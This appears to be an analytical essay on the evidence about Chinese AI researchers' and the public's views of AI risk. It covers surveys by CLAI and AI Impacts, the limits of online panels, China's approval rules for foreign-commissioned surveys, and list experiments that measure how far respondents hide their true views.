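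Yi Zeng, the lead author of both surveys, has long been concerned about extreme risks from AI, and he signed the pause letter. In an interview with the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Daily* (Shen, 2023), he said that companies were rushing to build large models while few people talked about how to guard against the risks. He thought a six-month pause would be better than no preparation but too short, and that AI might be a more urgent challenge than climate change. He also signed the May 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, as did two researchers at Tsinghua University, according to TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023).

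A sponsor's views can affect who responds even if every question is fair. AI Impacts, an American research group, sent roughly 20,000 researchers a survey that asked about, among other things, the probability of human extinction from AI. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many took an "AI-doomer" perspective. If sceptical researchers in China also declined to respond, or if Zeng's contacts shared his worries, both CLAI surveys would overstate concern.

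Recruitment could have inflated enthusiasm as well. Zeng also works on brain-inspired AI, and BAAI and the professional societies consist largely of people who have spent their careers making AI more capable. Such people are more likely than most to think that strong AI is possible and worth developing, so the share who favoured development (77 percent) may be as exaggerated as the share who saw an existential risk (68 percent).

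Zeng had publicly endorsed the pause, yet two-thirds of his 2023 respondents did not choose it, which suggests that they did not simply repeat his opinion. His influence, if any, more likely raised support than lowered it, so support for a pause in April 2023 was probably no higher than a third among the sort of Chinese people he could reach.

### The gap since 2023

No Chinese- or English-language survey limited to researchers or company staff in China appears to have asked about loss of control in 2025 or 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter that follows the subject closely, announced none in its post headlines from May to October 2026. Chinese developers do take part in surveys on other subjects. The question-and-answer site Zhihu and the model-sharing platform ModelScope surveyed 554 developers and users of AI coding tools for *The AI Developer Ecosystem Report*, which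 covers the developer ecosystem and its trends.

Newer surveys of AI researchers in general don't fill the gap. O'Donovan and colleagues collected 4,260 responses in mid-2024, and 8 percent of the researchers who named a country worked in China. That is about 300 people, as many AI professionals as CLAI reached in 2021. But the questionnaire was available only in English, and the team compared respondents' worries by factors such as gender and employer, not by country. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This result is hard to compare with the 33 percent who wanted a pause in China, because the surveys are more than three years apart and slowing development is a weaker measure than pausing it.

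Chinese professionals have had much to reconsider since April 2023, so the old percentages are a poor guide to their current views. Recent impressions suggest that a new survey would also need finer categories. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewees familiar with Chinese research circles described widespread scepticism that AI could rapidly improve itself. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, has the impression that Chinese AI companies now believe in artificial general intelligence but not in superintelligence. CLAI's term "strong AI" covered both, so developers could not indicate that they expected human-level AI but not superintelligence.

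## Chinese and Asian researchers in international surveys

Nobody appears to have surveyed AI researchers inside China about extreme risks since 2023, so the best available evidence is from international surveys that include some of them. AI Impacts has run the best-known of these surveys four times since 2016, and University College London (UCL) ran a larger one in 2024. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers who had studied in Asia gave a median 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similar disaster, compared with 5 percent for those who had studied in North America or Europe. Many of the researchers in the Asian group are not Chinese, and the gap is smaller than it looks, so the result is only limited evidence against the idea that Chinese researchers dismiss the danger.

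### Who counts as Asian

AI Impacts finds its respondents through their papers. For its 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025), it collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published the year before at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. It found working email addresses for 18,459 of them, and 2,778 (15 percent) responded.

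Grace and colleagues grouped respondents by the region where they took their undergraduate degree. Someone who took that degree at Tsinghua and now works for Google in California counts as Asian, as does someone who took it in Delhi or Tokyo. A researcher from Shanghai who took a first degree in Toronto and now works in Beijing counts as North American. It is therefore unknown how many people in the Asian group were educated in China, and how many of those now live abroad, where they may have adopted local views about AI risk.

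On the question of when human-level AI would arrive, about 39 percent of respondents with a known region were from Asia. The published count is 624 from Asia, 499 from Europe, 414 from North America and 72 from elsewhere.

Grace and colleagues used public information on samples of 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't to estimate that people in Asia responded at 84 percent of the overall rate, or roughly 13 percent instead of 15. The payment may be one reason for the lower rate. Everyone was offered $50, which had clearly raised the response rate in a pilot, but people in some countries could only give it to charity. The published account doesn't name those countries.

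### Expecting human-level AI sooner

The 2016 survey is the only one in the series with a well-known figure for China alone. Grace and colleagues define "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents educated in China gave a median of 28 years until then (around 2044), compared with 76 years (around 2092) for those educated in the United States.

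These 2016 figures predate modern chatbots. In 2023, respondents educated in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than other respondents did. This gap isn't directly comparable to the 48-year gap in 2016, which was between China and the United States rather than between Asia and the rest of the world. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, respondents educated in Asia expected such machines significantly sooner than those educated in North America.

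This fits badly with Zeng and Sun's suggestion, based on their 2021 survey, that Chinese scholars expect strong AI later than others do. It also removes one possible reason for dismissing the danger. Researchers who think human-level AI is a century away can reasonably leave the problem to others, but most of those educated in Asia seem to expect it within their own or their children's lifetimes.

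### More hopeful, and no less worried about extinction

Each respondent in 2023 answered two questions about very bad outcomes. One was about the overall long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence, assuming somebody builds it. Respondents divided 100 percentage points among five outcomes, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The table gives the median for each outcome.

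| Outcome | Asia | North America | Other locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| On balance good | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| More or less neutral | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| On balance bad | 10 | 15 | 17.5 |
| Extremely bad | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The columns don't add up to 100 because each figure is the median for that outcome alone. Respondents educated in Asia gave higher probabilities to both good outcomes and a lower one to a moderately bad outcome. The probability of an extremely bad outcome was the same across regions.

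The other question was about extinction itself. Respondents received one of three versions at random:

- the chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species"
- the chance that this happens because humans can't control advanced AI systems
- the chance that AI advances cause it within the next 100 years.

The median estimate of the chance of extinction was 10 percent for Asia and 5 percent for both North America and Europe. Grace and colleagues don't report how many respondents from each region answered this question. If Asia's share of respondents was the same as on the timing question, about 1,000 were from Asia.

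One group can be both more hopeful than another and more worried about extinction if it gives less probability to the outcomes in between. Suppose a researcher educated in Seoul gives the five outcomes, from best to worst, probabilities of 25, 35, 20, 10 and 10 percent, and one educated in Boston gives them 15, 30, 25, 25 and 5 percent. The first thinks a good outcome is three times as likely as a bad one, while the second thinks it is only one and a half times as likely. Yet the first also gives extinction-level outcomes twice the probability, because she gives the milder bad outcome only 10 percent, compared with the second researcher's 25 percent.

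Such combinations are common, so finding them in Asia is no sign of confusion or of something peculiar to Asian researchers. Among all 2023 respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48 percent still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues in which the largest group, 41 percent, saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with only 21 percent of the public.

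### Why 10 percent is not really double 5 percent

The two regional results still look inconsistent. Respondents educated in Asia gave extinction a median probability of 10 percent, but gave "extremely bad" outcomes, which include extinction, a median of 5 percent. One would expect the second figure to be at least as high as the first.

Rounding explains most of this puzzle. People mostly answer such questions with round numbers such as 1, 5, 10 or 20, so a median tends to stay at 5 until half the group answers 10 or more, and then jumps. In the whole 2023 sample, a four-point difference in the share answering 10 percent or more was enough to double the median. On the first version of the extinction question, 47 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent, and the median was 5. On the version about human inability to control AI, 51 percent did, and the median was 10.

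The published totals allow a rough estimate of how small the regional difference could be. Across the three versions, about 47 percent of all respondents gave extinction at least a 10 percent chance. For the Asian median to be 10, at least half of that group must have done so. If the Asian group made up 39 percent of respondents and exactly half of it gave 10 percent or more, the share among everyone else would be

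(46.5 − 0.39 × 50) / 0.61 ≈ 44 percent

So the gap may have been as small as 6 points. It may also have been much larger, but a doubled median doesn't show that.

The same reasoning explains the identical medians in the table. Only 38 percent of all respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 10 percent. If that share was 42 percent among Asian respondents and about 35 percent among the others, both medians would still be 5 percent. Responses to the two questions could therefore reflect the same modest difference, even though the medians differ for only one question.

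Averages would be more informative than medians, since they change gradually. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports an average of 16.2 percent and a median of 5 percent for the whole sample on the first version of the extinction question. If the lower half of respondents gave 5 percent or less, the upper half must have averaged at least 27 percent. Grace and colleagues don't report averages by region, so a few very worried people could be pulling up the average in any region.

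It's hard to infer much from any of this about respondents educated in China specifically. Suppose they made up half of the Asian group, and only 35 percent of them gave extinction a 10 percent chance or more. The Asian median would still be 10 percent if 65 percent of the others did, so Chinese respondents could be much more sceptical than Indian or Korean ones without the median showing it. A split that wide would be surprising, and I know of no evidence for it in the published results, but they can't rule it out. The team has released its anonymised data, which may allow someone to check.

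### The fourth survey

AI Impacts ran its survey again in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) ("It isn't only the tech companies' rebels who are afraid"), a Hungarian press report, gives the main figures. The team sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, about 10 percent. It analysed 1,580 of these after removing people it had invited by mistake.

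The median answer to the general extinction question was now 10 percent, the same as the median among respondents educated in Asia a year earlier, and the average was 18.3 percent. The median again makes the change look larger than it was. Across the three versions of the question, the share of respondents who gave at least 10 percent rose only from about 47 to 51 percent.

Despite greater concern about extinction, respondents did not clearly favor slowing down. Asked which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 percent chose a faster pace, 34 percent a slower one and 29 percent the current one. The share choosing a faster pace had fallen from 39 percent in 2023, while the share choosing a slower one had barely changed from 35 percent. In the newer survey that Sandle reports, a majority favored slowing or stopping, which suggests that opinion may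 have moved further since, although the questions differ.

Neither Portfolio nor Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report with matching figures, breaks the results down by region or country, so it is unclear whether respondents educated in Asia also became more worried or the others caught up with them. The survey team thinks researchers at leading AI companies are underrepresented because those companies publish less than they used to.

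A 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues offers a starting point for the trend. They contacted 2,652 researchers who had published at two of the conferences used in AI Impacts' surveys, and 524 took part. The median respondent gave extremely bad outcomes a 2 percent chance, compared with 5 percent in those surveys. Grace and colleagues' summary of the 2019 forecasts gives no separate figures for researchers educated in China.

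### What worries researchers most

The UCL survey sorts people by where they work, which complements AI Impacts' sorting by education. O'Donovan and colleagues randomly selected 99,516 researchers who had written AI papers posted to an online repository between January 2020 and February 2024. They offered no payment, and 7.6 percent responded.

Most respondents (87 percent) thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9 percent thought the risks are greater. The team also asked an open question about what worried respondents most, and sorted all 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three per answer. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and jobs (7.1 percent).

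Existential risk accounted for 3.4 percent of answers. Similar fears included alignment and control, at 4 percent, and people losing their agency, at 1 percent. If no answer fell into more than one of these categories, 8.4 percent of respondents were most worried about something close to loss of control, which would rank just behind misinformation. Only 1.4 percent said that nothing about AI worried them.

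Even separate results for the roughly 300 respondents who worked in China would be enough to detect only a large difference on existential risk. If 3.4 percent of 300 people named it, the margin of error would be about 2 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 5.4 percent. The closed questions, such as the one on benefits and risks, would give a more useful comparison.

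About half of the respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable. Of those, 5 percent named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 percent of those who disagreed. Researchers educated in Asia expect human-level AI sooner, so they may also be more likely to name these worries, but nobody appears to have tested this.

### Whether to ask for probabilities

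O'Donovan and colleagues think the way AI Impacts framed its 2023 survey undermines the findings. They object that it treats researchers as having special knowledge of the future, when working on AI may not help anyone predict its effects on humanity. They argue that asking for the probability of extinction hides how uncertain and divided researchers are, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also point out that an organisation focused on existential risk runs the survey series.

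Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and their own results give reason to doubt the forecasts. Respondents gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform humans at every *task* by 2047, but they gave the same chance that machines would be able to take over every *occupation* only by 2116, although the two events sound nearly the same. In a study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by almost six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were far lower when the question included examples of very unlikely events.

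The case for surveying researchers anyway is that decisions about AI depend on some view of the future, and no method of forming one is reliable. Researchers know the technology and have watched it develop, so their guesses are worth combining with other evidence. The average of many poor guesses can also be fairly accurate if the errors don't all run in the same direction.

The accuracy of Chinese researchers' forecasts hardly matters for judging whether they dismiss AI risk. A researcher who gives extinction a 10 percent chance may be badly wrong, but she isn't dismissing it. Sensitivity to wording is a bigger problem, because an answer that changes with the phrasing may not reflect a settled opinion. AI Impacts got medians of 5 or 10 percent from all its extinction questions, which is some evidence that opinions are settled. But none of those questions included examples of unlikely events,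 so the similar medians don't rule out the effect that Karger found.

The objection about hidden disagreement applies more to headlines that report only a "5 percent chance of extinction" than to the survey itself. Grace and colleagues publish the spread of answers as well as the medians, and 64 percent of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. They also had respondents rate eleven other scenarios, and 86 percent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

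The invitations described the topic vaguely as "the future of AI progress", but they named the sponsor, AI Impacts, and linked to its past surveys, so recipients could find out what to expect. Only 10 percent of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so the sample probably wasn't made up mostly of people already committed to worrying about AI. Some sceptics may still have left on seeing the questions, as Thomas Dietterich did. Of the 3,270 people who opened the questionnaire, 492 answered nothing. If all 492 would have put the chance of extinction below 10 percent, the share putting it at 10 percent or more would fall from about 47 percent only to about 40 percent. This calculation doesn't cover people who never opened the questionnaire. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such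 surveys may instead attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Such optimism could raise estimates of both the benefits and the dangers.

How researchers are asked also affects their apparent concern far more than the known regional difference does. The results range from UCL's 3 percent to CLAI's 68 percent. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 58 percent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. In a 2022 survey of language researchers, which Grace and colleagues also summarise, 36 percent agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. Comparing CLAI's figure with any one of the others therefore can't show that Chinese respondents are more worried.

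*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 international experts, who rated the likelihood and severity of 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if developers and governments carried on as usual. "Catastrophic" included financial losses above $100 billion, a much lower threshold than human extinction.

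Researchers can "dismiss" the danger by thinking it unlikely or by worrying more about something else. The probability question measures the first, and the open question measures the second.

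## Who is asked and who permits the asking

Most evidence about Chinese public opinion on AI comes from online panels. Foreign pollsters who use them must work through a licensed institution in China, and for many subjects the government must first approve the questionnaire. Including the people these panels miss could lower the Chinese figures for optimism, though probably not by enough to close the gap with the United States. The approval rules may be a more serious limit for questions about catastrophe, because they can deter pollsters from asking them.

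### How an online panel is built

In China, as elsewhere, survey panel companies recruit members through advertisements, apps and partner websites. Members state their age, sex and region when they join, and earn points or a few yuan for each questionnaire they complete. When a pollster orders 1,000 interviews, the company invites members until it has filled a quota for each group, such as women aged 25 to 34 in the eastern provinces.

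This process loses people at each step. Someone without a smartphone never sees the advertisement, and someone who struggles to read gives up halfway. Panels therefore tend to underrepresent rural, older, poorer and less educated people. Quotas only partly correct this. A 68-year-old woman in a Gansu village who enjoys online surveys can fill a place reserved for older rural women, but she is probably far more comfortable with technology than her neighbours.

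Pollsters acknowledge that their online samples don't represent the whole population. Ipsos (2025) describes its respondents as "online adults under age 75", which excludes people 75 and older and everyone offline. Ipsos also states in its standard note on method that its samples in many middle-income countries are more urban, educated or affluent than the population, and in earlier surveys it included mainland China among those countries. S&P Global's *China leads the charge in GenAI adoption in Asia-Pacific* (2026) also limits its claims to online adults. It reports that 89 percent of those in China had used AI tools in the past year, so a Chinese online sample is likely to consist mostly of AI users.

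Results from other middle-income countries suggest how much it can matter who is asked. Ipsos and Pew Research Center both surveyed eleven of them, including Indonesia, India and Brazil, and Pew designed its surveys to represent all adults. In each of the eleven, at least 66 percent of Ipsos's respondents said they had a good understanding of what AI is, and in Indonesia 91 percent did. Yet in the median middle-income country, 28 percent of adults had heard nothing at all about AI, according to Pew's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026).

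The contrast is partly unfair, because Pew's median also covers seven other countries, such as Bangladesh and Nigeria, and people may exaggerate how much they understand. But people who have never heard of AI are unlikely to belong to an online panel. China has wider internet access than most of these countries, so its panels probably miss fewer of them.

### What the missing people could change

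The effect of incomplete coverage on a national figure is simple to calculate:

national share = *c* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × *q*

Here *c* is the share of adults the panel stands for, *p* is the share of those adults who are optimistic, and *q* is the share of everyone else who are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a panel stands for 60 percent of Chinese adults and that 85 percent of them are optimistic about AI. If half of the other adults are optimistic, the national figure is

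0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.71

or 71 percent. If 85 percent of the others are optimistic too, it is 85 percent. A pollster who published 85 percent would be 14 points too high in one case and exactly right in the other, and the panel's own answers could not show which.

Even if none of the adults the panels don't reach were optimistic, the national figure would still be 51 percent, well above the 32 percent of Americans who trust AI in Edelman's poll or the 39 percent who see more benefit than harm in the figures Sacks cited. Poor coverage alone can't account for the Chinese lead on these questions unless panels represent far fewer than 60 percent of adults.

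Leaving out people who are offline can distort figures for AI use more, since they can hardly use chatbots. If the panel again represented 60 percent of adults and nobody else used AI, S&P Global's 89 percent would fall to 53 percent of all adults.

When a panel doesn't represent the whole population, its estimate of how many people hold a rare opinion can also be off by a large proportion. If 5 percent of the people the panel represents seriously feared an AI catastrophe, and 15 percent of everyone else did, the national figure would be 9 percent, nearly twice what the pollster reported.

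The adults these surveys miss may not be more fearful, though. Pew Research Center found that in many middle-income countries, people with more education and higher incomes were more likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, largely because poorer and less educated people were more often unsure. In India, Indonesia and Malaysia, adults under 35 were also more likely to expect job losses than those aged 50 and over. If China is similar, a young, educated panel would overstate the fear of losing jobs to AI and understate how many people have no opinion. In the worked example, the half of unreached adults who aren't optimistic could be mostly undecided.

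### Licences and approvals

The basic rules for surveys with foreign involvement are the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *涉外调查管理办法* (*Measures for the Administration of Foreign-related Investigation*, 2004). They apply to any survey that a foreign organisation or individual commissions, funds or helps to run. Planning to share the results with one is enough, even without foreign funding. The rules do not cover purely Chinese surveys, which may help explain how CLAI could ask so directly about existential risk.

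A foreign organisation may not run a survey in China by itself. It must use a licensed institution, and each licence lasts three years. The licence is enough for a "market" survey, which collects information about the performance and prospects of goods and commercial services. Any other collection of information about society by questionnaire or interview is a "social" survey, and officials must also approve each one.

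By these definitions, a question about whether AI "products and services" have more benefits than drawbacks looks much like market research, while one about human extinction does not. Officials may draw the line elsewhere in practice, but if they follow the text, a foreign pollster needs only a licensed partner to ask about AI products but has to submit a question about extinction to the government. The rules would then make it easiest to ask the kind of question on which Chinese respondents look most optimistic.

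Applicants for a social survey must identify the foreign client on the National Bureau of Statistics of China's application form, *涉外社会调查项目申请表*. If the client is a person, they must also give the client's nationality and employer. They submit the contract, the survey plan and the full questionnaire with the form. The bureau's standard for handling these applications, *行政许可事项实施规范*, gives national officials three working days to accept an application and 20 more to decide. They can extend the decision period by ten days. Provincial offices handle surveys confined to one province.

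After approval, the pollster can't change the project without applying again and submitting the revised questionnaire. The questionnaire's front page must show the approval number and the issuing office, so respondents know that the state has seen the questions.

The fines for breaking these rules are small. The fine for a non-profit survey without approval is 500 to 1,000 yuan (about $70 to $140), and the maximum for a commercial one is 30,000 yuan. A polling company has more reason to worry about its licence, because applicants must have no record of serious lawbreaking in the previous two years. A company that earns most of its money from surveys about consumer products would be risking that income by asking an unusual question about AI.

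The bureau still applies the 2004 measures and the State Council's *Regulations for the Implementation of the Statistics Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), but newer laws on data and espionage have added a less predictable risk. The Data Security Law of 2021 restricts how companies send abroad data that officials class as important. The Personal Information Protection Law of the same year sets conditions for exporting data about identifiable people. A pollster can avoid much of this difficulty by sending its foreign client only anonymous totals, though the client then can't check individual answers or reweight the sample.

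The Counter-Espionage Law, as revised in 2023, is harder to plan for because its definition of espionage extends beyond state secrets to other documents and data related to national security and interests, without defining them precisely. An ordinary poll about AI products would be an unlikely target, but a foreign-commissioned survey of engineers at Chinese AI companies would be much riskier, since their answers about loss of control might reveal what their employers are building or how well they protect it. The law may therefore discourage surveys of developers more than surveys of the public.

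### Whether officials refuse questions about AI

Article 7 of the 2004 measures bans foreign-related surveys that could endanger national unity, reveal state secrets, disrupt ethnic solidarity, undermine social stability or spread "any cult or superstitions", among other harms. Officials have a lot of discretion because the article lists consequences rather than forbidden questions.

*Statistics Bureau Explains Regulation of Surveys Involving Foreigners* (2004), by the CECC, a US government commission that monitors China, summarises how officials explained the rules that year. The officials said they wanted to protect national security, including state secrets and social stability. The commission thought the rules also seemed designed to stop people from using surveys to spread religion. Questions about religion, ethnic minorities and territory therefore seem the most likely to be refused.

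AI does not appear in Article 7, but an official could still argue that a survey about human extinction might alarm people and so harm social stability. Officials who refuse an application must give the applicant their reasons, but they need not publish the decision, and no count of refused AI questions appears to exist.

AI risk is not a forbidden subject in general, since foreign pollsters have asked about it in China. ComRes, Gallup and Ipsos all asked Chinese respondents about harm from AI, and KPMG and the University of Melbourne did so after the revised espionage law took effect. However, none of them is known to have asked Chinese respondents whether their own government was handling the danger badly, which would be a more sensitive question.

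In 2025, Ipsos asked people whether they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. The published report covered 30 countries but not China, and on average 54 percent said they did, ranging from 81 percent in Singapore to 31 percent in the United States. The 2026 report covered China but appears to leave the question out. The omission is very weak evidence of political pressure, because Ipsos had introduced the question in 2025 as one of several additional ones for exploring that year's theories about nervousness, and pollsters often drop such questions after a year.

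### A missing outside check

Pew Research Center's 2026 survey of AI attitudes in 37 countries did not cover mainland China. It covered 18 high-income and 18 middle-income countries, as well as the West Bank and East Jerusalem. Pew also used the same fieldwork for a report on how people in other countries view China.

Pew's last national survey in China appears to date from 2016, and Pew doesn't say why China is missing from its 2026 AI results. Pew may have stopped polling there because of a law that put foreign non-profits under police supervision from January 2017, but without a statement from Pew, this is a guess based on timing. The 2004 rules can't be the whole explanation, because Pew polled in China for more than a decade after the bureau issued them, and the revised espionage law came too late to explain why Pew stopped.

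A Chinese figure from Pew Research Center would be useful because Pew's questions allow for mixed feelings. In the eleven middle-income countries that both Pew and Ipsos surveyed, a median of 65 percent told Ipsos that AI products excite them. Pew asked whether people were more excited or more concerned about AI in daily life, and let them answer "both". Across all the middle-income countries in Pew's survey, a median of 13 percent were more excited and 31 percent were more concerned. Most of the gap between 65 and 13 percent probably comes from the wording, and some from who took part. If Pew asked its question in China, the share who were more excited would very likely be far below the 83 percent who told Ipsos they were excited.

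### Probability surveys by Chinese universities

Chinese social scientists can reach people whom online panels miss. Renmin University runs the Chinese General Social Survey, and Peking University runs the China Family Panel Studies, which returns to the same families every few years. Both use probability samples, selecting counties at random, then villages or urban neighbourhoods within them, then households. Interviewers can visit households without internet and read the questions aloud to people who can't read them. These surveys also have gaps. For example, the original Peking University sample left out several provinces, including Xinjiang and Tibet.

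Neither survey's published results appear to cover AI causing extinction or escaping human control. Tsinghua asked about uncontrolled AI in its survey on international security, but it surveyed people online using quota sampling.

Adding one AI question to an existing household survey would be much cheaper than starting a new survey. The existing survey's 8,000 respondents would also include about eight times as many people with rare opinions as a typical international poll. If foreign researchers paid for the question, the survey would fall under the approval rules, so a Chinese university is best placed to add it.

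### How caution removes questions

A survey question can be dropped before any official sees it. In a hypothetical case, a client in London drafts twenty questions about AI, including one on extinction. Her Chinese partner isn't sure how officials will react and suggests dropping that question, since an objection to it could delay the other nineteen. She agrees, and the statistics bureau approves the remaining, uncontroversial questions. Nobody has formally censored the poll, but it contains no information about attitudes toward extinction risk, and readers may take the omission as a sign that nobody in China cares about it.

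Slow approval can also keep questions out of surveys. CLAI collected its responses to the pause letter within two weeks of the letter's publication. A foreign-commissioned social survey submitted for approval the day the letter was published could have waited more than a month for a decision, even without an extension. By then Americans had answered several polls on the same proposal. The rules against unapproved changes also make it hard to add a question about an event after the application, such as a serious AI accident.

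No one knows how many questions about catastrophe have been dropped in this way, and commercial habits may have removed more of them than fear of officials. Companies that pay for surveys usually want to know whether people will buy and use AI, and in most countries they have little reason to ask about extinction. If a pollster asked a question everywhere except China, that would be good evidence of refusal or caution. But Pew's 2026 findings concern jobs, inequality and everyday feelings about AI, and the Ipsos Monitor mostly covers products, trust and work, so the largest recent polls contain few questions about extinction to compare across countries.

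## Whether answers are candid and comparable

Chinese respondents' answers may not match their private opinions, or may not mean what the same answers would mean from Americans. Political scientists' estimates of how much people in China overstate their support for the government range from 4 to about 35 percentage points. Nobody appears to have made a similar estimate for AI. Subtracting even the largest of these figures from China's net-benefit score leaves it above the American one, but answers about extinction are much less robust.

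### Preference falsification

*Preference falsification* means giving a public answer that differs from one's private view because of social or political pressure. Timur Kuran coined the term to explain the rapid decline of the Soviet Union, according to Carter, Carter and Schick, in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (The CCP is the Chinese Communist Party.)

Respondents may feel this pressure without fearing punishment. Truex (2025), in *What We Know About Public Opinion in China*, writes that he has never heard of anyone in China getting into trouble over a survey answer, although respondents can't be sure who will see what they say. He also quotes the scholar Yasheng Huang, who has found that some Chinese respondents treat a questionnaire as an exam and try to guess the standard answer. Someone who has never considered whether AI does more good than harm,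 and so has no contrary opinion to hide, might agree that it does because that sounds correct.

### How a list experiment works

A *list experiment* estimates how many people hold a sensitive view without any of them revealing it individually. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2022), in *Is Putin’s Popularity (Still) Real?*, describe one they ran in Russia in January 2015, with about 1,600 respondents. They divided the sample at random into two groups. One group saw the names of three politicians and said how many of them, but not which, they supported. The average was 1.11. The other group saw the same three names plus Vladimir Putin, and the average was 1.92. Since the groups differed only by chance, the extra support must be for Putin:

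1.92 − 1.11 = 0.81

About 81 percent supported him, compared with 86 percent when the researchers asked directly. The 5-point difference could be due to chance.

If a respondent answers "two", nobody can tell which two items she supports. But an answer of "four" or "none" reveals her view of every item, so researchers try to choose a set that few people will support or reject in full.

The method also needs very large samples. If individual counts typically vary by about one item around their average, the margin of error with *n* respondents is roughly

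1.96 × √(4 / *n*)

With 1,600 people, the margin of error is about 10 points, close to what Frye and colleagues got. A direct question to the same number of people would have a margin of about 2 points.

People may also undercount long lists for reasons unrelated to politics. To check for this, Frye and colleagues ran placebo experiments on figures whom Russians could safely praise or criticise. In 2021 the list method put support for both Fidel Castro and the former Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev 22 points lower than direct questioning did. It put support for Putin 19 to 24 points lower in most of that year's experiments. The team concluded that much of the gap for Putin could come from the method. Without the placebos, they might have concluded that about a fifth of Russians were lying about him.

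### Estimates for China

The table compares direct questions with list experiments in China. Figures are percentages, and the gap is in percentage points.

| Study | Sample | View | Direct | List | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang, 2012–13 | National, face to face | Trusts central government | 92 | 88 | 4 |
| Nicholson and Huang, 2018 | 1,602 online | Trusts central government | 90.4 | 76.7 | 13.7 |
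| Same | Same | Trusts local government | 72.3 | 67.0 | 5.3 |
| Same | Same, without neutral answers | Supports removing the presidential term limit | 59.6 | 37.0 | 22.6 |
| Carter and colleagues, 2020 | Two online waves of about 2,000 | Supports Xi Jinping's leadership | About 95 | 65–70 | Nearly 30 |
| Same | Same | Considers China's system of government the best | 85–89 | Just over 50 | About 35 |
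| Li and colleagues, 2014 and 2015 | Two national surveys, face to face | Trusts county or district officials | 37.8 | 23.4 | 14.4 |

Carter and colleagues report the largest overstatement. They used quotas to match their samples to the census, and their average gap was 28.5 points (their conclusion gives 25.5). That is about twice the 14-point average in a review they cite of studies from authoritarian countries. They also think respondents may still have feared online surveillance when answering the list question, in which case true support would be even lower.

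Inattention could account for part of these gaps. Respondents who pick a number at random give an average of 1.5 for a three-item list and 2 for a four-item list. The difference is 0.5, so careless answers pull every estimate toward 50 percent. If half the sample answered at random and the rest answered honestly, 95 percent support for Xi would appear as about 73 percent. Carter and colleagues tested for inattention by asking about harmless subjects, such as hiking, both directly and in a list. About half of their respondents failed the test, but excluding them changed the results little. This is reassuring, but it doesn't replace a placebo experiment on a harmless opinion.

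Another result supports their reading. When asked directly, only 8 percent of those who said they wouldn't protest gave fear as their reason, but the list estimate for refusing to protest out of fear was nearly 40 percent. Undercounting alone would have made the list estimate too low. Random answers could have raised it, but they would have to be very common to raise it that far.

At the other extreme, Wenfang Tang added a list experiment to the World Values Survey, an international household survey, and found a gap of only 4 points. Carter and colleagues object that some of his harmless items, such as attending a weekly sports match, were verifiable, which weakens the anonymity. Interviewers in China have also reported seeing respondents count items on their fingers.

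*In Search of Self-Censorship* (Shen and Truex, 2020) summarises experiments by Xuchuan Lei and Jie Lu in which respondents didn't give more politically correct answers when told that the survey was affiliated with the Communist Party. This counts against the idea that people adjust their answers to whoever is asking. But people who assume that the state can read every survey have no extra reason for caution when an interviewer mentions the Party, so general caution could produce the same result.

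Nicholson and Huang's (2022) result in *Making the List* falls between Tang's and Carter's. They asked people how many of four groups they trusted (neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users and the police), and added the central or local government to the list for some respondents. Their estimate of trust in the central government has a 95 percent range from 56 to 97 percent, so the true overstatement could be more than 30 points or zero.

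In one study, people who adjust their behaviour to make a good impression overstated their trust in the central government more than others did. This trait made no clear difference on the question of the presidential term limit, which the government had removed only weeks earlier. Wanting to make a good impression may therefore explain some of the overstated trust, while fear may matter more on the most sensitive subjects.

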